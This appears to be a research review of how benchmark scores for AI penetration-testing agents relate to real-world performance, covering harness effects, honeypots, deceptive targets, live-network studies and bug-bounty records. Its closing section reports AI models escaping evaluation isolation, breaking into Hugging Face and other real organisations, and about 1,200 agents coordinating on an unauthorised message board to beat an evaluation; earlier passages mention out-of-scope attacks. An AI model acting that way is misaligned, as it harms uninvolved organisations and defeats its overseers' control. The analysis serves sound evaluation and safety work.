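Harnesses sometimes differed more clearly in cost than in score. Liu and Han found that with GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. Cost can affect a hacking score when the test has a spending limit, as ProjectDiscovery's did, because an expensive harness reaches the limit after fewer steps.

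### Harnesses tuned for a test or for production

Vendors can also raise a score by fitting the harness to the benchmark. Cobalt says it tuned a configuration to score 99% on hacking benchmarks and then shelved it. Cobalt sells human testing, so it has an interest in persuading customers that benchmark scores mean little.

A developer can tune a harness to a benchmark without cheating, for example by reading the failed runs, noticing that the agent gives up too early or searches in the wrong places, and rewriting the prompt. Some of these changes would help on any target, while others would help only on the benchmark. The equation given earlier has no term for a harness that suits particular targets, but this matters when a buyer compares finished products, because each vendor tunes its own harness.

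A harness can also fit one model too closely. Zhang and colleagues cite a coding harness that its developers tuned for one model and that scored lower with another. If a security vendor replaces the model in its product, the old score may no longer predict the product's performance well, even if the new model is generally more capable.

The harness can affect an agent's conduct as well as its success rate. Gertler and colleagues report that, in preliminary results from one of its own evaluations, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the agreed scope could be more than 100 times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in its research set-up.

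## Experiments that make the target more realistic

Researchers can also keep the agent fixed and change the target. They add one feature of a real organisation's systems, such as a firewall or a second machine, and measure how much the score changes. As with a change of harness, the ranking of agents can change only if some agents' scores drop more than others'. If every agent scores zero, the harder test can't be used to rank them.

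### Secure services beside the vulnerable one

On many practice targets, the only program that accepts outside connections is the vulnerable one. A real server usually runs several such programs, such as a database, a mail server and a file server. Most have no known flaw, so an attacker has to work out which one to attack.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, measured how much this matters. They took 30 publicly known flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server, and set up ten servers for each. On five, the vulnerable program ran beside one secure service. On the other five, it ran beside three, chosen at random from 14 common on the internet. The agent received an instruction to take control of the server and no information about it beyond its address. It had about 40 steps or 40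 minutes per attempt, and a server counted as breached if any of three attempts succeeded.

Luo and colleagues ran 19 models in the same simple harness. Success rates ranged from 12.0% to 69.3% with one secure service and from 10.7% to 68.7% with three. The average fell from 38.9% to 36.2%, or 2.7 percentage points. (The paper gives the gap as about 7.3%, which is the relative difference.) A few models did slightly better with three secure services. The models ranked almost the same in both conditions, with a rank correlation of about 0.97.

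The largest reversal was between two models from the same family. Qwen3-32B fell from 29.3% to 17.3% while Qwen3-235B rose from 21.3% to 25.3%, so Qwen3-32B went from leading by 8 points to trailing by 8. With 150 servers in each condition, chance would typically produce a swing of about 7 points. This 16-point swing would be notable if someone had predicted it, but it is the most extreme among 171 possible pairs.

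Adding three services makes the test only slightly more realistic, since a client may hand over several hundred addresses. Luo and colleagues saw agents use up their budget attacking secure services, more often on the servers with the extra services. But most failures had other causes. In 46% of failures the tools couldn't do the job, and in 42% the model used the tools badly. One agent ran a scan that left out the higher-numbered ports, so it found only the secure service and spent its effort there.

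The agents relied heavily on Metasploit, a public library of ready-made attacks. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because Metasploit already included an attack for it. When Metasploit had no attack for a flaw, agents usually failed. The study therefore mostly measures whether an agent can recognise outdated software and configure a known attack against it. Criminals do this too, so the skill matters in the field. The results are much weaker evidence of how agents would perform against an application that a company wrote for itself, for which no ready-made attack exists.

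The study also offers some support for the idea that one general ability underlies success on many kinds of target. For the 14 models with a score on LiveBench, a general test of language models, success at breaching servers correlated with that score at 0.89 in the simpler condition and 0.83 in the crowded one. But the models date from mid-2024 to December 2025, and such a wide range of quality raises correlations. All of them are now old, so the 69.3% figure describes past performance. Extra services may well still have little effect, because the two best models lost only 0.6 and 2.0 points in the crowded condition.

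### Less information at the start

Luo and colleagues gave so little information because they think other benchmarks give too much. They say that AutoPenBench often gives the agent the name and version of the vulnerable software, and that CVE-Bench supplies the address, the port, a detailed objective and sometimes the steps of the attack.

CVE-Bench can be run with or without a description of the flaw, so researchers can measure how much the description helps. According to the March 2025 results listed in *CyberEvolver*, agents exploited up to five of the 40 flaws (12.5%) with the description and up to four (10%) without it. This small difference doesn't show that descriptions hardly help, because the agents could exploit few flaws in either condition and a description only helps an agent that can act on it.

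In Wan's experiment with VAST, a guide to the workflow raised the number of successful runs more than sixfold, which shows how large the effect of a hint can be when agents have the other skills they need. The effect of removing a hint therefore depends on the agent as well as the hint, so we can't assume that a measurement made with 2025 models applies to current ones.

### Several machines, and a firewall

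*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds complications in stages. It starts with 17 known flaws, each on its own machine. Human practitioners' success rates on these had ranged from 30% to 86%. Seven more challenges involve several machines, and the agent doesn't know how many are vulnerable. In another five, the agent must take over one machine to reach the next. The last three put a vulnerable application behind a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks.

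Seven models attempted each challenge up to five times. Three of them show the pattern, with scores here as a share of the available credit:

| | One machine | Several machines | Chained machines | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |

The four groups contain different flaws, so harder flaws could explain some of the decline. In one comparison that kept the flaw the same, several models could exploit it when the vulnerable machine stood alone, but none could when that machine was one of several.

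This looks like a much bigger effect than the 2.7 points Luo and colleagues found. PACEbench tested weaker models, which probably explains part of the difference. Its secure machines were also more distracting. They run complete applications such as WordPress, with many pages and forms to try, while a patched database that requires a password gives an agent little to explore. If that explanation is right, the number of secure services matters less than how much time an agent can spend on each one.

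Chains are difficult for the more basic reason that each step adds a chance of failure. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time, independently, will complete three steps in a row only 51% of the time. In *PACEbench*, agents often took the outermost server of a chain and then got stuck inside the network. He et al. list another benchmark that scores 346 tasks drawn from separate stages of a penetration test. The average score was 0.41, and decision-making was the weakest stage. If 0.41 were a success rate and the stages were independent, an agent would get through three of them 7% of the time. Real agents can retry a step, so the true figure could be higher, but an agent can score respectably on isolated stages and still do poorly on whole engagements.

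The agents' zero scores on the firewall tasks are limited evidence of how they would perform in the field. Liu and colleagues chose current versions of three widely used open-source firewalls with no publicly known weakness, so the agents had the difficult task of finding a new way through. With only three tasks, an agent that could get past half of all such firewalls would still fail all three one time in eight. The tasks also had no way around the firewall, whereas an agent attacking a whole company could look for a system that the firewall doesn't cover.

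All seven models are at least a year old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested newer ones on the same benchmark in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335 overall, about 39% higher than the 0.241 scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the original seven. GPT-5.2 scored 0.280. Some of the improvement could come from the harness rather than the models, since Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% higher in their own harness than in CAI, an open-source alternative. The higher scores also don't show that any agent got past a firewall, because an agent could score 0.8 overall without solving any of the firewall tasks.

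*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested six leading AI systems on simulated networks with the same prompts and budgets. They completed a fair share of the tasks, including some that required breaking into one machine and then compromising others on the network. The paper still concludes that they are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Agents have therefore made progress on the kind of multi-step attack that most of the 2025 models failed to complete, but a client paying for a complete test could not rely on them to deliver it.

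### Targets that mislead the agent

Some defences deceive the attacker rather than openly blocking the attack as a firewall does. The classic example is a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a valuable system and records what intruders do to it.

*AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot that is designed for AI agents and adapts its replies to what the agent has just tried. Eight agents attacked a web application that had a real database injection flaw. They successfully exploited the flaw 95.8% of the time without the honeypot and 79.2% of the time when the application also contained it.

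Those percentages are exactly what 23 and 19 successes out of 24 would give, so there may have been as few as 24 runs in each condition. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The decoy can also do damage that a success rate doesn't measure. In one example from the paper, the decoy's replies led the attacking agent to hand over its own API key, the credential that lets software use an online service. An agent could lose its operator's credentials this way and still go on to solve the task and get full marks.

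*ATOBench* tests deception more carefully. Its target is Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop. A program between the agent and the shop lets every request through but alters certain replies. The flaw remains and the attack works, but the agent sees evidence that it failed. Every run with altered replies is paired with a run with unaltered ones, using the same model, prompt, tools and budget. Five 2026 models made 450 runs in total, all in the same harness.

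A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of the flaw and reported it, and a log supported the claim. In the injection task, altered replies made a successful attack look like a failed login or an empty search. In the basket task, another customer's basket appeared to be empty and to belong to the agent. In the token task, the reply left out sensitive data that the shop normally exposes when a user logs in.

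| Task | When replies were altered | Success with honest replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| Another user's basket | First two times | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Login token | Once | 84.0% | 58.7% |

The experiment can't show whether agents were easiest to fool in the injection task because of the type of flaw or because the deception never stopped. In the other two tasks, an agent that checked again would eventually see the truth. An agent could still have exposed the deception in the injection task by writing its requests differently, since the program altered replies only to requests written in certain ways. In 19 of the 75 deceived runs, the agent tried a substantially different approach, but it never obtained proof. Agents mostly repeated themselves, taking a median of 14 more actions than in the honest runs. Doubling the time limit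 in a follow-up with 18 pairs of runs didn't help.

The token task gives the best evidence here that a feature of the target can change how models rank. With honest replies, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 73.3% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 60.0%. With altered replies, GPT-5.5 fell to 20.0% and GLM-5.2 rose slightly to 66.7%, so *D* is 13 points and Δ is −60 points. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, so chance would typically move Δ by about 23 points, and this is the most extreme result among ten pairs of models on that task. The reversal is probably real, but its size is likely an overestimate. If the reversal is real, an ordinary benchmark with honest targets would not have revealed it.

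Most companies don't build deception into their systems, so it would be wrong to subtract these losses from every benchmark score. They matter most to organisations that do use deception. Those organisations benefit when a criminal's agent gives up, but if their own authorised tester is deceived in the same way, its report will miss a flaw that is still there.

### Finding every flaw on the target

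All the tests above give the agent a specific goal, but a client usually wants a list of every vulnerability. Wiz Research and Irregular saw agents raise more false alarms when they had no signal that they had finished, so switching to this open-ended task could matter as much as any change to the target.

Conde and colleagues built an evaluation around the longer task, telling each agent to find and exploit every vulnerability at a given address. The three targets contain the 108 flaws mentioned earlier: 60 in a practice bank, 28 in another deliberately vulnerable application, and 20 in the XBOW challenge. These are still practice applications, so the added realism comes from the task and the scoring.

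To mark an agent's report, security researchers first write the ground truth, a list of the flaws known to exist in each target. A language model then compares every finding in the report with every entry on the list, and may link one finding to several entries if the wording is vague. Finally, an algorithm chooses the one-to-one pairing that credits the agent with the most flaws. An agent that reports the same flaw three times gets credit once, and the extra reports count as duplicates. Findings not linked to any entry count as false alarms.

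To check the marking, Conde and colleagues tested candidate judges on 50 findings that people had already judged, half of them real. GPT 5.4 Mini got about one wrong on average, and they chose it as the judge. That is a good result, but its error rate on new findings is probably a little higher because they used the same 50 findings to choose it.

Two measures summarise a report. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of known flaws that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

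F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A variant called F0.5 gives precision more weight, which suits a client who has little time to investigate false alarms.

Conde and colleagues tested nine combinations of harness and model, running each three times on every target. Two of the harnesses, Strix and PentAGI, are open-source penetration testers, and each ran with four models. The third, Claude Code, is a general coding agent and ran only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the researchers work at Ethiack, but none of the three harnesses is an Ethiack product.

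No setup found all the known flaws in a single run. Claude Code had the highest F1 score and was the cheapest and fastest, but about 19% of its findings were false alarms. For Strix, running the same model, about 5% were false alarms, but its recall was 19 percentage points lower. A flag test would not have shown this trade-off between false alarms and missed flaws.

### Merging the runs

When Conde and colleagues merged the findings from three runs, the top of the ranking changed but the rest stayed much the same. On single runs, Claude Code led Strix with Sonnet by 7.5 points on F0.5, though that lead could easily have been due to chance. After merging, Strix with Sonnet had the highest F0.5 of all nine setups. Its recall nearly doubled because its runs had found different flaws, and merging them added few false alarms.

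PentAGI with the same model had the opposite result, with an F0.5 after merging below its single-run average. Merging can lower the score because true findings tend to repeat across runs, while false ones may be new each time. Suppose an agent reports the same 30 real flaws in every run, along with 10 different false alarms. One run has a precision of 75%. Three merged runs contain 30 real flaws and 30 false alarms, so precision falls to 50% and recall doesn't improve. A client who plans to test every month should therefore consider merged scores, and may want a different product from a client who tests once a year.

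All these figures depend on the list of known flaws. The researchers started with the flaws that the applications' makers had disclosed, then added others they found through repeated experiments and their own analysis. An agent isn't penalized for missing a flaw that nobody has found, so true recall is probably lower than reported recall. This would be a bigger problem with a company's own software, which has no published list to start from.

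### What three runs can establish

Conde and colleagues admit that three runs per setup are few, so they report Cohen's *d* alongside a significance test. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large.

Their main example compares PentAGI and Strix, both running Claude Sonnet. PentAGI's F1 score was 12.35 points higher, with a *p*-value of 0.0577. If the two setups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. This just misses the usual 5% threshold, but *d* is 2.17. Conde and colleagues argue from the large *d* that the difference is substantial and the significance test was too weak to confirm it.

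Dividing the 12.35-point gap by the *d* of 2.17 gives a standard deviation between runs of about 5.7 points. With three runs on each side, the standard error of the gap is 5.7 × √(2/3), or about 4.7 points. For samples this small, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction, which makes it 12.35 plus or minus 13 points. PentAGI could be anywhere from very slightly worse to about 25 points better. The interval for *d* runs from about −0.1 to 4.2, a range from no effect to a very large one.

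Reporting *d* adds no independent evidence because, with three runs per side, *d* is the statistic from the significance test multiplied by 0.82. An estimate of *d* from so few runs is also very noisy and, on average, about 25% too high, although Conde and colleagues describe *d* as independent of sample size. Two identical setups would show a "large" *d*, in one direction or the other, in roughly 38% of such comparisons, so a developer who kept every change that showed a "large" improvement would keep many useless ones.

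The paper runs 24 tests, comparing the four best setups in pairs on four measures. The smallest *p*-value is 0.0043, so none of the differences passes a Bonferroni correction, which would require a value below 0.0021. That correction is too strict here because the measures overlap, and some of the differences are large enough to take seriously anyway. Claude Code's 19-point lead over Strix in recall has a 95% interval of about 10 to 28 points. The results reasonably support the claim that Claude Code finds more of the flaws on these targets than Strix, but they give much weaker support to any precise figure for PentAGI's lead.

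More runs would reduce part of this uncertainty. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran each of four models 100 times against one machine hosting Juice Shop and two other vulnerable services. With 100 runs per setup and the same spread, the uncertainty in PentAGI's lead would shrink from 13 points to about 1.6. But the estimate would still cover only the same three applications. Conde and colleagues found that the order of setups can change substantially from one target to another, and more runs on the same targets would not reduce that uncertainty. To forecast performance on a company's systems, an evaluator who can do 300 runs would usually learn more from three runs on each of 100 targets than from 100 runs on each of three.

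## Observations on real software and live organisations

Each of those experiments changed one or two features of a practice target. A real organisation can differ from a practice target in all of those features at once, and nobody planted its flaws. Only a few groups have published tests of agents on real systems, and even fewer also report the same agent's score on practice targets.

### Agents and professionals on one live network

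Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran the best-designed field test, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They asked ten professional testers and several agents to find flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. Some of the researchers work at Gray Swan AI, a security company, and OpenAI gave the project an unrestricted gift.

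The researchers also built one of the harnesses, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only GPT-5. Another rotated among five supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit:

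- If the tester exploited the flaw: severity + detection + exploitation
- If the tester only confirmed it: severity + detection − 0.2 × exploitation

False reports cost nothing under this system, although they would waste a client's time.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 points, behind one professional, who scored 111.4, and ahead of the other nine. It would also have come second if only severity had counted, so its high rank doesn't depend on the unusual choice to reward difficulty. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2, ahead of five professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points.

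Existing harnesses did much worse. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, scored 38.6 and beat two professionals. CyAgent, a simpler research harness, beat none of them with either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three others found nothing. Incalmo stalled while mapping the network, and Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without refusals. A buyer reading a practice score could easily miss the risk of refusal. Claude Code had the highest F1 score on practice applications in the evaluation by Conde and colleagues, though with a newer model.

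The agents also raised more false alarms than the professionals. Each version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings. Nine of the mixed version's findings were valid, as were six of the GPT-5 version's. The professionals submitted 71 between them, and 69 were valid. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page.

The second-place finish and the $18 hourly cost in the paper's abstract belong to different versions of the agent. The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and finished seventh. The mixed version finished second and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the researchers' estimate for a professional, which they based on the average American salary. The agents' costs exclude the pay of the researcher who watched every run, ready to stop it, and of the university employee who monitored the network. On the other hand, a client usually pays a testing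 firm more than the tester's salary.

The professionals had much less time than the one or two weeks that Lin and colleagues describe as typical for a penetration test. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results are therefore good evidence about finding flaws in a real network, but not about getting past its defenders. The results also come from only one run of each agent, using models from 2025.

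### Practice scores for the same agents

Three of these agents also have scores on Cybench, the set of flag exercises in which Milner and colleagues found many unsupported solves. Lin and colleagues ran the two GPT-5 agents on it themselves and took the Claude agent's score from a public leaderboard.

| Agent | Cybench | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 points |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 points |
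| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 points |

The two GPT-5 agents have almost the same score on Cybench. Their percentages match 18 and 17 solves out of 37, so they probably differ by a single exercise. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent, although anyone comparing the two harnesses by their Cybench scores would have expected little difference.

Lin and colleagues expected this because they designed ARTEMIS to plan and to keep working for many hours, and neither ability helps much in an exercise with one machine and one flag. CyAgent reported that it was finished after just under two hours, and Codex did so in under 20 minutes. ARTEMIS was still submitting findings hours later because it summarises its progress, clears its memory and starts a new session.

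The gap depends on very few findings, though. Two of the GPT-5 version's six valid findings were factory-set passwords on server-management devices, worth 14 points each. Without them, its lead over CyAgent falls from 33.8 points to 5.8. The passwords count as field performance, because a criminal could have used either one. But they also show that a real network can contain flaws much easier to exploit than those in a hard exercise, and that the difficulty is finding them among 8,000 machines.

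In the two CyAgent rows, GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 11 points on Cybench but trails it by 4 on the live network. This reversal is weak evidence, because each model had four valid findings and one more finding of average value would have put GPT-5 ahead.

The comparison of these three agents is the closest thing to a predictive-validity study found in the search for this topic. Three agents are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they do give an example of a harness whose advantage appeared on real systems and not on the proxy.

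### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Lin and colleagues also investigated why ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the professionals had found. They had the GPT-5 version look again for four of them, with hints ranging from a detailed description to only the machine's name. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one with only the machine's name, and it found each flaw with at least one level of hint. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them.

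Koyalwar found the opposite on Argus, where agents that failed had usually found the right flaw but couldn't exploit it. The two studies used different models, and Lin and colleagues made only one attempt at each hint level. But the contrast makes sense, because an Argus application has few places to look for a flaw. If searching is the main difficulty in the field, a benchmark that makes searching easy mostly measures other skills.

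The results for human testers were similar. When XBOW tested five professionals on its 104 challenges, the best one solved 85% alone, and all five together solved 87.5%. On the university network, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but nobody found more than 13. Apart from two flaws that most participants found, nearly all were reported by only one or two people. A second tester therefore helped far more on the real network than on the practice targets, where the gain was almost nothing. A solve rate doesn't measure how well a tester finds flaws that others would miss.

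Agents and people also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server, but none of the professionals did, because modern browsers wouldn't load its web page and the agents didn't need a browser.

### Two commercial agents on two real applications

Real software is easier to study than a live organisation because a tester can use a private copy without risking anyone's data. *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* (Carettoni and Trummer, 2026) used private copies to compare commercial agents from Aikido and XBOW. Both researchers work at Doyensec, a security consultancy. Aikido paid for the study, had some say in its constraints, and could decide whether to publish it in full or only quote from it. Doyensec says Aikido had no part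 in collecting or presenting the results.

Doyensec narrowed a public list of about 1,092 self-hosted projects to 442 suitable web applications and picked two at random: Fider, which collects feedback from a product's users, and Photoview, a photo gallery. Each agent tested each application once, for $4,000, with access to the source code. Doyensec's staff checked every finding by hand. They didn't try to count missed flaws, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in either application.

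XBOW had more valid findings than Aikido on Fider but fewer on Photoview, although both are real applications from the same list. On Fider, 24 of XBOW's 25 findings were valid, as were 17 of Aikido's 19. On Photoview, all seven of XBOW's findings and all 32 of Aikido's were valid.

XBOW's lead on Fider is doubtful, however. Seven of its findings came from one mistake in the code, and counting them once would leave it with 18 findings to Aikido's 17. Doyensec did not merge Aikido's findings in the same way. Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark*, which tabulates Doyensec's severity ratings, lists three critical or high-severity findings for each agent on Fider. The two agents may well have drawn there, but a buyer could not have predicted from a draw that one would find more than four times as many flaws as the other on Photoview. If results on one real application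 predict results on the next this poorly, results on a few practice applications are unlikely to predict them better.

The conditions weren't quite equal. Aikido's agent had two user accounts on each application, but XBOW's product accepted only one, and its support staff recommended using an administrator account. Having only an administrator account makes it harder to notice when one ordinary user can see another's data, and Carettoni and Trummer say XBOW may have missed some flaws as a result.

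The administrator account may also have made the Fider test more disruptive. XBOW's agent locked itself out by changing the login settings, and later deleted its own test account. The server became unresponsive twice, probably because it ran out of resources, and the application sent over 4,800 emails. Doyensec had to block two functions and move to a larger server, and the test took six days. XBOW's test of Photoview ran smoothly, and both of Aikido's tests finished within nine hours. The Fider test could have done real damage on a customer's live system, and a count of valid findings would not show it.

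Aikido and XBOW mostly found different flaws. Doyensec matched only three of their findings on Fider and four on Photoview, though it compared them quickly and suspects there were more matches. On its count, the agents together found 38 different flaws in Fider, so Aikido found at most 45% of the flaws there and XBOW at most 63%. Two runs of one product can also find quite different flaws, since Strix's recall nearly doubled when Conde and colleagues merged three runs with the same model. The small overlap therefore doesn't prove that Aikido and XBOW have different strengths.

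Aikido's own account of the study shows how results can change when a vendor retells them. It describes XBOW as testing without access to source code, although Doyensec uploaded the code. It also gives the overlap as three findings across both applications, but the report lists seven.

Neither agent has a practice score in this comparison. XBOW's 85% came from a 2024 version, and Doyensec couldn't see which models either product used in 2026.

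### Later runs by vendors

Hacktron ran another agent, which it sells, on the same version of Fider after Doyensec had published. The table compares the three agents. The last column gives the share of valid findings that the agent and the human reviewer rated at the same severity.

| Agent | Reviewer | Reported | Valid | Severity matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido | Doyensec | 19 | 17 | 76% |
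| XBOW | Doyensec | 25 | 24 | 71% |
| Hacktron | Hacktron | 31 | 27 | 22% |

Hacktron presents its 27 valid findings as the best result, at a cost of $350 and 27 minutes. Its row is weaker evidence than the other two for several reasons:

- Hacktron judged its own findings. Of the 27 it accepted, 13 were low severity and five merely informational, which is where a lenient reviewer and a strict one are most likely to disagree.
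- The run took place after Doyensec had described the kinds of flaws in Fider and named one of the most serious. There is no evidence that Hacktron's agent used this information, but Aikido and XBOW could not have had it.
- Hacktron chose to test only one of the two applications, and a vendor can choose not to publish a bad result. The gap between Fider and Photoview shows how much the choice of application can matter.

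The 22% is more believable than the 27 because it is unflattering. Hacktron's agent rated 20 findings as critical or high, and Hacktron's own reviewer kept only six of them at those levels. The other two agents also overrated severity, but less often. Across both applications, Doyensec changed 25 of their severity ratings, lowering 23. An agent that overrates severity can bury the serious flaws in a long list of findings marked urgent, and a flag test doesn't detect this.

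Hacktron also tried to measure what its agent missed. It listed ten recent security fixes by Fider's maintainers and found that its agent had reported eight of the flaws they fixed, including all the critical and high-severity ones. This is a sensible way to get a partial list of the flaws in real software. But Doyensec had sent its confirmed findings to the maintainers at the end of April, so the list probably consists largely of flaws that other AI agents had already found, and it would leave out any flaw that all such agents overlook.

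Escape, a fourth vendor, ran the same two agents on both practice and real applications, which is rare. The agents were its own product, Cascade, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Escape describes as running without a harness. The practice target was Duck Store, a vulnerable application that Escape built. The counts below are for runs with source code.

| Application | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
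| Duck Store (built for testing) | 17 | 20 |
| Fider (real) | 7 | 28 |
| Photoview (real) | 8 | 28 |

Cascade leads on all three, so the practice application ranks the two agents correctly. But Cascade's lead is small there and large on the real applications, much as Cybench understated the gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent. Escape attributes the small gap to Claude relying on published answers for Duck Store. This is hard to assess because Escape writes in one place that no model had memorised the application and in another that its answers are public. A simpler possibility is that Duck Store contains only about 20 flaws, so both agents found most of them and Cascade could not lead by much.

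Escape sells Cascade, so it has an interest in this result. It also did its own checking, and reported no false alarms in any of Cascade's runs on the real applications. It attributes the whole difference to the harness, even though Cascade sends different steps to different models. The direction of the result is plausible because it agrees with what Lin and colleagues found, but the fourfold gap needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

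### XBOW's benchmark and its bug bounties

XBOW is the best-known agent with both a benchmark result and a long record against real companies. After scoring 85% on its own challenges, it entered bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that hosts them. It reached the top of the site's American ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of the nearly 1,060 reports it submitted:

| Outcome | Reports |
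|---|---|
| Resolved by the company | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

XBOW's own figures contradict its statement that companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Companies accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports with a decision. Another 23% were duplicates, which usually means that the flaw was real but somebody else had reported it first. Companies marked the remaining 28% as informative or not applicable. According to XBOW, some of those described real flaws that the companies' rules excluded, so the false alarm rate is probably below 28%.

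The 85% is a solve rate, while the 49% is the share of the agent's reports that companies accepted, so comparing them doesn't show whether the agent does worse in the field. An agent that attacked a thousand companies, found one flaw and had its single report accepted would have an acceptance rate of 100% and a success rate of 0.1%. XBOW doesn't publish how many targets its agent attacked without finding anything, so nobody outside the company can calculate a field success rate.

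XBOW also built a scoring system to choose the targets with the best expected return from the hundreds of thousands of possible ones on HackerOne. The score reflected factors such as the technology a site used, the number of pages an attacker could reach and whether a firewall protected the site. XBOW concentrated on certain types of flaw as well. A client can't be selective in this way because it needs its own systems tested.

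People at XBOW then reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The acceptance rate therefore measures the agent and its human reviewers together, and the agent alone may have produced many more false alarms. The ranking also favours whoever can submit many valid reports, which is much easier for a program than for a person with limited time.

Some selection effects may understate the agent's ability. Many outsiders have already searched for flaws in companies with bug bounties, so the easy ones may be gone. The 208 duplicates are consistent with this, since others had already reported those flaws before XBOW did. An organisation that has never been tested could be considerably easier to attack.

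Even with these problems, the record is good evidence that the agent could find real and sometimes serious flaws in systems that XBOW didn't build. In one 90-day period, companies rated 54 of its findings as critical and 242 as high. It also found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used remote access product, which affected over 2,000 machines. These results show that it had learned more than the habits of flag challenges. The record is much weaker evidence that the 85% benchmark score predicted this success. XBOW kept developing the agent between the two tests and used its HackerOne results to improve its models, so the benchmark tested an earlier version of the agent than the one that topped the ranking.

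### Reports from practitioners

People who use AI tools at work can describe problems that benchmarks and leaderboards don't measure. In June, Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) surveyed 158 security practitioners who used AI-assisted tools. Of the 147 who had used them to generate findings, 87.8% had encountered findings that needed significant manual validation.

The 87.8% figure combines two answers about how many AI findings needed heavy checking. Of the 147 respondents, 61.2% said between 5% and 25% of findings did, and 26.5% said more than a quarter did. For most respondents, then, the large majority of findings did not need this extra work. Pentest-Tools.com's *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said* does not separate the two answers, and uses the combined figure to promote the company's own AI tester, which it advertises as producing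 no false positives.

The survey covers AI-assisted tools in general, and most of them may not be autonomous agents. Only 18% of the respondents were penetration testers or red teamers (specialists who simulate attacks), while 22% were IT managers. The survey doesn't name any products, so its results can't be matched with practice scores.

The survey is more useful as evidence about what happens after an agent reports its findings. Only 20.3% of respondents said their team had a process for handling more than 500 AI-generated findings from one engagement, and 29.7% said that number would be unmanageable. Doyensec's reviewer needed about seven hours to check XBOW's findings on Fider, nearly all of which were valid. A client who can't check all the findings may not benefit from an agent that finds twice as many flaws.

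Respondents also used AI much less for the work that flag tests concentrate on. About 74% used it for scanning and discovery and 69% for writing reports, but only 37% for exploiting flaws and chaining them together. Pentest-Tools.com suggests that practitioners keep AI away from steps where mistakes have serious consequences. They may also have tools that don't exploit flaws. When asked what the tools lacked, respondents most often named an understanding of business logic, such as knowing that a discount code should work only once per customer. An application with that kind of flaw runs exactly as coded, so to find the flaw, the agent has to work out what the owner intended.

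### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In 2026, some agents attacked real organisations during tests meant to stay inside a practice environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, several OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said earlier that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI was testing them on a hacking benchmark and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks.

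METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they tried to work out how to beat the evaluation.

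Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models accessed the systems of real organisations. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), the models were working in another company's practice environment. They had been told it was an offline simulation, but it had a live internet connection.

These incidents are strong evidence that hacking agents can succeed on more than toy applications. Nobody had designed Hugging Face's systems to be breakable or told the agents that a way in existed. One such case is enough to show a regulator that a model can do this under some conditions. A client has more reason for caution, because the OpenAI models had reduced safeguards and the most capable one was not on sale.

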